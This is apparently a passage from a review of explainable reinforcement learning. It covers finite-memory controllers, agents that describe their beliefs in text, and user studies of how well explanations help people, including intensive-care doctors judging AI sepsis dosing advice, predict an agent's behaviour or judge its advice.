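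### Memory states with readable rules

If engineers have a model of the problem, they can calculate a finite-state controller directly. Even if it has only a few memory states, the rules for each one can fill a huge table. In *Explainable Finite-Memory Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) replace these tables with decision trees. In each memory state, one tree chooses the action and another chooses the next memory state. The policy stays exactly the same, so the trees are faithful to the controller and perform just as well.

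One of their examples is a mouse in a maze with a row of squares along the top and three identical corridors leading down. Cheese is at the bottom of the middle corridor, with traps at the bottom of the others. The mouse starts in a random place and can see only which sides of its square have walls. Its controller has two memory states:

- In the first, the mouse goes up if it is in a corridor and left if it is in the top row. It switches to the second state when it reaches the top-left corner or the top of the middle corridor, which it can recognise from their walls.
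- In the second, it goes right along the top row until it reaches the middle corridor, then down to the cheese.

In a corridor, the mouse goes up in the controller's first state and down in the second, although it sees the same walls. The car also takes opposite actions for identical camera images, but here a reader can find the reason. In the first state, the mouse doesn't yet know which corridor it is in, and going up takes it away from a possible trap and towards a place it can recognise. The controller doesn't label its states, so the reader has to work out what each one means from the rules for entering and leaving it, which is easy with two states and much harder with 50.

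The trees are usually much smaller than the tables, especially for the rules that change the memory state:

| Problem | Memory states | Table rows for changing state | Tree nodes for changing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (small grid) | 7 | 24 | 9 |
| Refuel | 5 | 555 | 45 |
| Avoid | 9 | 121,837 | 1,381 |
| Intercept | 5 | 176,714 | 19,551 |

Azeem and colleagues point out that table rows and tree nodes aren't strictly comparable. The last row also shows that a controller with only five memory states can be far too complicated to read.

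Readable rules can also look wrong to someone who doesn't know the objective. In the refuelling problem, the tree shows a rover on a slippery grid driving in circles and refuelling whenever it can. The objective, which the tree doesn't show, was to find a policy certain to reach the target, with no reward for speed. Circling is acceptable under that objective because the rover sometimes slips an extra square and will eventually reach a second fuel station by accident.

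The trees can also show when the controller is gathering information. In a model of heart disease, the controller starts with an electrocardiogram, which provides information about the patient's condition but doesn't treat it. Depending on the result, it recommends medication or more tests, and it recommends an invasive procedure only after a positive stress test. In later memory states, it chooses some treatments at random because the planner had explored only part of the problem. The team suggests combining the controller with human expertise in those states. The model is only an illustration, and nobody tried the policy on patients.

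### Agents that learn their own memory states

In *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents*, Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii (2023) trained agents to use a small set of memory states from the start. At each step, one part of the network uses the previous observation and memory state to choose a new memory state, and another uses the current observation and the new memory state to choose the action. After training, they ran the agent 10,000 times and drew a graph of every combination of observation and memory state it reached.

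They tried this on the tiger problem, with ten memory states and all rewards divided by 100. According to their reading of the graph, the agent opens a door after two or more growls in a row from the other side. If that is exactly right, the agent's rule is flawed. After growls from the left, right and right, the agent would open the left-hand door, but the probability that the tiger is on the right is only 0.85, so the expected loss is 6.5 points on the original scale. Because the graph gives an engineer a rule to check, she can calculate that an agent following it would score about 2.3 points per round, compared with about 4 for the best policy.

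The graph also showed a wasted move in a second task, in which the agent has to read a sign at the start and remember it until it reaches a fork. When the sign pointed right, the agent stayed at the start for an extra step. The researchers didn't try changing a memory state by hand to see whether the agent then turned the other way, which would have been a simple way to confirm what the state means. They accept that their method would be harder to apply to tasks with a large or continuous hidden state.

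### Agents that describe their situation in words

A network can also learn to describe its situation as it acts. *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, September 2026) presents an agent that produces five short lines of text at every step. The lines give its position and direction, its goal, the current subgoal, its last action and whether that brought it closer, and what it is carrying. Only 24 of the text's 90 words and symbols vary.

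The agent works in a 9-by-9 grid and sees only a 5-by-5 area in front of it. Nobody tells it the goal or the rules, such as which two objects combine to make a third, and it gets a reward only if it succeeds. During training, a program uses the simulator's full information to write the correct text, and the agent learns both to predict that text and to earn rewards.

This helped the agent learn. Across 60 tasks, with ten training runs for each, it did better than an otherwise identical agent on all 15 medium tasks and on 40 percent of the hard ones. Both agents solved the easy tasks and failed to solve the hardest.

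The researchers also describe the text as a readable account of what the agent believes, but their evidence for this is weaker. The network produces the action and the text as separate outputs, both computed from the same internal list of numbers. It never uses the text to choose the action. The agent could therefore write that its subgoal is to pick up a key while choosing its action for some other reason.

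They tested the connection in two ways. First, they trained small classifiers to read facts from the shared numbers, such as whether the target was in view. These facts were easier to read in the agents that had learned to write the text, so the information was available to the policy. As with the probes in the Sokoban networks, this doesn't show that the policy used it. Second, they left out some of the lines and retrained the agent. On two medium tasks, an agent that learned to state only its position and last action did well, while one that learned to state only its goal and subgoal did badly. This shows which lines help training, but not that a particular statement led to a particular action. If anything, it suggests that the agent can act well without learning to state its goal.

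Another problem with the subgoal line is that the program works out the correct subgoal from the hidden rules of the task, so the agent learns to state what it *should* be trying to do. If the agent misunderstands the task and heads for the wrong object, the text may still name the right one. GPT-4 made a similar mistake in the rescue experiment.

The text also doesn't show how sure the agent is. In the tiger problem, an agent that wrote only the most likely answer would produce the same sentence after one growl from the left as after two. The designers could easily improve this by displaying the probability that the network already calculates for every possible word.

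Nasir and colleagues could test whether the stated belief drives the action by changing the shared numbers so that the text names a different goal, then checking whether the agent goes there. Bush and colleagues did this kind of test with the plans in their Sokoban network. It would be easier with Nasir and colleagues' agent, because the text output already shows which numbers correspond to each goal.

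## Whether explanations help people judge an agent

Researchers can check whether an explanation is faithful by changing the numbers inside a network. To find out whether it helps anyone, they have to test people, because a reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a faithful explanation. Most researchers don't do this. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study.

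### What researchers can measure

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask people whether they trust the agent or feel they understand it. Their answers help a designer choose a display that people will be willing to use, but don't show whether those people are right about the agent. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should also set tasks with answers they can check. The table includes several of their suggestions. It also includes two other tasks that matter for deployment, finding the cause of a failure and deciding when to overrule the agent.

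| Task | How researchers know the right answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | They run the policy | People may guess it, and one action reveals little about a long plan |
| Identify the agent's goal | They chose the reward | They have to train a separate agent for each goal |
| Say what change would alter the action | They run the policy on the changed situation | A counterfactual explanation may give away the answer |
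| Find the cause of a failure | They planted the fault | Real faults may be harder to find |
| Work with the agent | They score the team | A team can do well without an explanation |
| Decide when to overrule the agent | They have an independent judgement of each recommendation | Often nobody knows the best decision |

For the last task, researchers need to count good and bad recommendations separately. Suppose a doctor receives 80 good recommendations and 20 bad ones. Without explanations, she follows 56 of the good ones and 6 of the bad ones. With explanations, she follows 76 and 18. Her agreement with the system rises from 62 to 94 percent, and she correctly follows or rejects its advice in 78 cases instead of 70. But three times as many patients now receive bad treatment on the system's advice, which researchers would miss if they measured only agreement.

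### Guessing an agent's goal in Ms. Pac-Man

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. The first earned points for eating dots, the second for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, and the third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so its goal was to die quickly.

The researchers recruited 100 adults online in Britain and North America. Each person saw a screen from the game with an explanation of what the agent was doing, and chose one of the four goals, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation and rated each kind from 1 to 5.

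| Explanation | Right goal | People with at least 3 of 4 right | Rated understanding | Rated ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Description of its next action in words | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 | 2.72 |

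If everyone had guessed, about 5 people in 100 would have got at least three right. Only the videos did much better than that.

The average for expected rewards hides a large difference between goals. People recognised the agent whose goal was to die 50.5 percent of the time, but did little better than chance with the other three. Towers and colleagues point out that this was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it from a minus sign without understanding its plan.

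People shown descriptions of the next action did best on the agent that tried to survive, identifying its goal 46.5 percent of the time. But they answered "survive" to 36 percent of the questions with this explanation across all agents, so much of that success may have come from a tendency to guess "survive".

The saliency maps consistently misled people. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. For example, people most often thought the agent trying to die was trying to eat dots. As with the tunnels in Breakout, they probably saw which parts of the screen mattered to the network and supplied their own sensible reason.

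Even with the videos, people had trouble telling apart agents whose goals led to similar behaviour. They recognised the agent that hunted ghosts 69.3 percent of the time, but they mistook the agent that ate dots for the ghost-hunting one slightly more often than they identified it correctly.

People's feeling of understanding was a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated the videos and the next-action descriptions almost equally for understanding, although people's accuracy with the two differed by 24 percentage points. They gave expected rewards the lowest rating for understanding, although this explanation came second in accuracy. Confidence was more informative for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31 percent for "unconfident" answers to 60 percent for "very confident" ones. For next-action descriptions, people were confident or very confident in 55 percent of their answers, but only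 about 28 percent of those were right. Of the 48 "very confident" answers, 21 percent were right, which is worse than guessing.

The methods might rank differently for other purposes. This task favoured the videos because a goal is easier to infer from several seconds of play than from one move. SARFA, which explains a single move, helped players solve chess puzzles in an earlier test. The study also had no group that watched ordinary clips of the agent playing, so the videos may have worked only because they showed more of its behaviour.

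Towers and colleagues add that some participants found the instructions confusing, that the survey had only four questions per method, and that they didn't check whether participants were still paying attention later in the survey. The agents also sometimes pursued their goals poorly, which would make those goals harder to recognise.

### What an arcade game can show about high-stakes use

Neither 53 percent nor 22.5 is a reliable estimate of how well an engineer or a doctor would do. The participants had no training with the explanations, spent a median of 14 minutes on the whole survey, and faced no consequences for being wrong. Ms. Pac-Man also shows the whole board, so the agent's actions don't depend on the kind of hidden state that makes a car stop at an apparently empty crossing.

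The game's big advantage is that the researchers know the agent's goal, because they chose it. Hospitals rarely have a known right answer to compare against, since nobody knows the ideal dose for a particular patient with sepsis. A game can therefore show that people are confident but wrong, which a study of real treatment decisions might miss. Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies, with different tasks and explanations, that also found low accuracy and high confidence. These findings are good reason not to accept ratings as proof that an explanation works.

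The agent whose goal is to die is also a useful test case for debugging. Engineers most need explanations when an agent has learned something they would never have intended, and their idea of a sensible goal could then mislead them, as happened with GPT-4 in the rescue experiment.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Singh and colleagues got much better results with a narrower question. They showed 70 people videos of their coffee-making agents failing and asked what had changed in the kitchen. Everyone also saw four snapshots of the attempt, and 37 people saw each snapshot paired with a generated picture of what the agent would have needed to find there. People answered by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

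| What the researchers changed | Right with the pictures | Right without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

People with the pictures also reported less mental effort and took no longer than people without them. This is strong evidence that the pictures helped with the task, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random and the difference was large in every case.

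However, the pictures almost gave away the answer. If a stove is in one place in the snapshot and another in the generated picture, a person can spot the difference without understanding the policy. The agents were also deliberately brittle. A robot trained in varied kitchens might fail for several reasons at once, and its world model might not produce such a clear picture. The study did not test whether people could use what they had learned to get the agent to succeed, which was the method's purpose.

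The group with pictures also reported more trust, although both groups had watched the same agents fail. That makes sense if they meant trust in the error reports, which had become more useful. If they meant trust in the agents, the explanation had made people trust a fragile system more.

### Predicting the next move

In the study of explanations written by language models, Zhang and colleagues asked 29 people to predict the next move of an agent in the rescue mission, first without an explanation and then with one. With an explanation based on the decision tree, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high as with no explanation, 14 times as high as with an explanation that a model wrote from examples of the agent's behaviour, and 18 times as high as with a plain list of the tree's tests.

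Together, these ratios suggest that people did worse with the explanations based on examples than with no explanation, although the researchers don't report a direct test of this. The same seems true of the plain list. The list came from the same tree as the successful explanations, so people may need help turning accurate information into a prediction.

People's preferences didn't match their performance. They showed no significant preference for the tree-based explanations over those written from examples, even though the example-based ones had led to much worse predictions. In interviews, some said they liked an explanation that didn't fit what the agent was doing because it might be right for a different agent. Participants also preferred explanations by a human expert to the tree-based ones, although there was no significant difference in how well they predicted with the two.

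Surprisingly, people predicted about as well when an explanation contained false statements as when it didn't, and mostly liked it no less. This may be because a false detail about a room doesn't matter if the explanation is right about where the agent is going, or because people were poor at spotting false statements and didn't notice them. Neither reason is reassuring for an investigator, who needs the details to be true. The study also had only 29 participants, all university students, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

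### Choosing the safer agent

Shefin and colleagues ran a larger study, with 270 people in nine groups of 30. The agent had to reach a target without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. Each group received one of three explanations: estimates of reward and risk at single moments, a graph of the whole policy, or xSRL, which combines the two. Each group also saw the agent protected by one of three safety methods. People predicted what the agent would do at a risky moment, said why, and judged whether it would reach the target safely.

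| Explanation | Right about unprotected agents | Right about protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates at single moments | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph of the policy | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Both (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Adding the estimates to the graph made no difference for the unprotected agents, for which an explanation of risk would be most useful. For the protected agents, it led to 10 more correct answers out of 270. One of the paper's numbers for the graph also seems to be wrong, because the separate results for the three safety methods (80, 40.2 and 73.3 percent) average 64.5 percent, not the reported 73.7.

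The researchers then asked participants whether the protected or the unprotected agent was safer. When shown estimates at single moments, 93 percent chose correctly for one safety method but only 40 percent did for another, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing. With xSRL, 70 to 90 percent chose correctly across the three methods, and with the graph alone, 80 to 90 percent did.

The main weakness is that every group received an explanation. People had also watched videos of the agent failing without protection and succeeding with it, and might have chosen the safer agent from those alone. The study can therefore compare the three explanations, but can't show that any was better than no explanation.

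### A robot that reports what it senses

Few experiments test explanations of an agent that acts on beliefs about hidden facts. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes one in which people worked with a simulated scouting robot. The robot used a POMDP to work out from its sensors whether a building was safe, then advised its partner. Each person completed three missions of eight buildings each.

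The researchers compared eight versions of the robot, half of which had a faulty camera. Some versions gave only a verdict, such as "this place is safe", while others added a confidence level or what two or three of their sensors had detected. Both the robot's ability and the type of explanation affected how much people trusted it, how often they followed its advice and how often they made the right decision. People working with the faulty robot made better decisions when its explanations were better.

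A designer would hope for this result, because the explanation mattered when the robot was likely to be wrong. A verdict alone is the same whether the robot is 55 or 97 percent confident. If the robot also reports its confidence or its readings, its partner may notice that the evidence is weak or that one sensor disagrees with the others. But such a report can help only if it reflects the missing information, and the car that leaves hidden vehicles out of its model would report high confidence and be wrong.

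### Intensive-care doctors and recommended doses

The most relevant studies of professionals concern sepsis, for which the AI Clinician recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive-care clinicians used a system of this kind on real patient cases. HealthITAnalytics, in *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs*, reports that each worked through four cases while thinking aloud. Explanations generally made the clinicians more confident in the system, but they often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another, which the researchers call negotiation. A measure that records only "accepted" or "rejected" would misdescribe many of these decisions.

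In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured how much advice changed the doses doctors prescribed. They gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 written cases each and asked them to prescribe both drugs. For each case, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with a chart of the patient measurements that had influenced it most.

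| What the doctor saw | Average change in fluid, ml per hour | Average change in vasopressor, micrograms per kg per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are measured from what doctors prescribed without advice. The AI's recommendation clearly influenced the doctors, but the explanation had no additional effect. They spent about as long on a case with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds). They rated its usefulness about 2 out of 5 on average, and their ratings didn't predict how closely they followed the explained advice.

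Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons. The recommendation alone may already have persuaded every doctor it could, or the doctors may have stopped reading the charts after a few cases. Some doctors commented that the measurements in the charts made no medical sense as reasons for the recommendation. The study tested only this simple kind of explanation, and it used written cases, so doctors couldn't see how patients responded to treatment. It can't show whether the new doses were better, because there was no agreed right answer and none of the advice was deliberately bad.

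Most evidence on how doctors respond to bad advice comes from other parts of medicine. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10 percent correctly disagreed with wrong advice about a skin problem. In another study, on choosing psychiatric drugs, explanations didn't stop doctors from being misled by recommendations that the researchers had deliberately made poor.

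### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how doctors respond to unsafe advice on treating sepsis. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients and prescribed doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor. An unsafe recommendation might be to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

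The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The first figure rises to 92 percent if it includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion. When the nurse, following a script, argued for an unsafe dose, doctors changed their minds 5 percent of the time.

The doctors were evidently good at spotting extreme doses, but the explanations may have had nothing to do with it. Every recommendation came with four of them:

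- how much better the agent thought its choice was than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the risk of death
- the five most influential measurements
- the three most influential training cases

To find out whether the explanations helped, the researchers would have had to show the same unsafe doses to other doctors without any explanation. Less extreme errors would also make the test harder and probably more realistic.

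In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), the same team used eye-tracking glasses to record where doctors looked, and analysed the 19 for whom the glasses worked. These doctors looked at the AI's screen 37 percent more when its advice was unsafe, but nearly all the extra attention went to the recommended dose. Each explanation got an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. Their ratings of the explanations' usefulness had no relation to how much they looked at them. The extra attention may have gone to the dose because a doctor can recognise a wildly excessive one without reading why the system chose it.

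A doctor can also stop a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as how far a doctor moved from the original dose towards the recommended one, as a share of the distance between them, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. The same share can mean a larger change in dose when the recommendation is extreme. If a doctor first chose 0.10 units and the system recommended 0.50, moving a quarter of the way would take her to 0.20, twice her original dose.

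### When doctors improve on poor advice

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested the wording of advice instead of explanations. Their system estimates a patient's risk of dying under each of twelve combinations of fluids and vasopressors. In old records it seemed to do better than doctors overall. Under three of the team's four definitions of a complex case, the comparison slightly favoured the doctors, but it was too uncertain to be conclusive.

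The team gave 228 American critical-care doctors up to six complex cases each. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and the third saw one to three options to avoid. Every doctor also made one decision without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments in advance, so the researchers could compare each decision with the experts' view of the best treatment.

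| Advice | Best treatment if doctors had always followed it | Best treatment in practice |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.1% |
| One recommendation | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |

Doctors given a single recommendation made significantly better decisions than those told what to avoid, although the researchers had thought that less directive advice might protect doctors from the system's mistakes by leaving more of the reasoning to them. No group did significantly better or worse than doctors without advice, so the study doesn't show that the system improved care.

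Doctors who saw one recommendation chose it in only 26.8 percent of cases. They were drawn to it about as much when it was poor as when it was good, a sign of over-reliance. But when it was poor, they tended to choose a neighbouring treatment more often, with slightly more or less of one or both drugs, and these choices were often the best available. Seven doctors, five of them in this group, wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". These comments are weak evidence, since most of the doctors wrote nothing similar.

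Choosing a neighbouring treatment works if the best treatment is one step from the recommended one, as it often was in these cases, but it could keep a doctor too close to a recommendation that was badly wrong. The experts' ratings are also opinions about written cases, so they don't show which patients would have survived.
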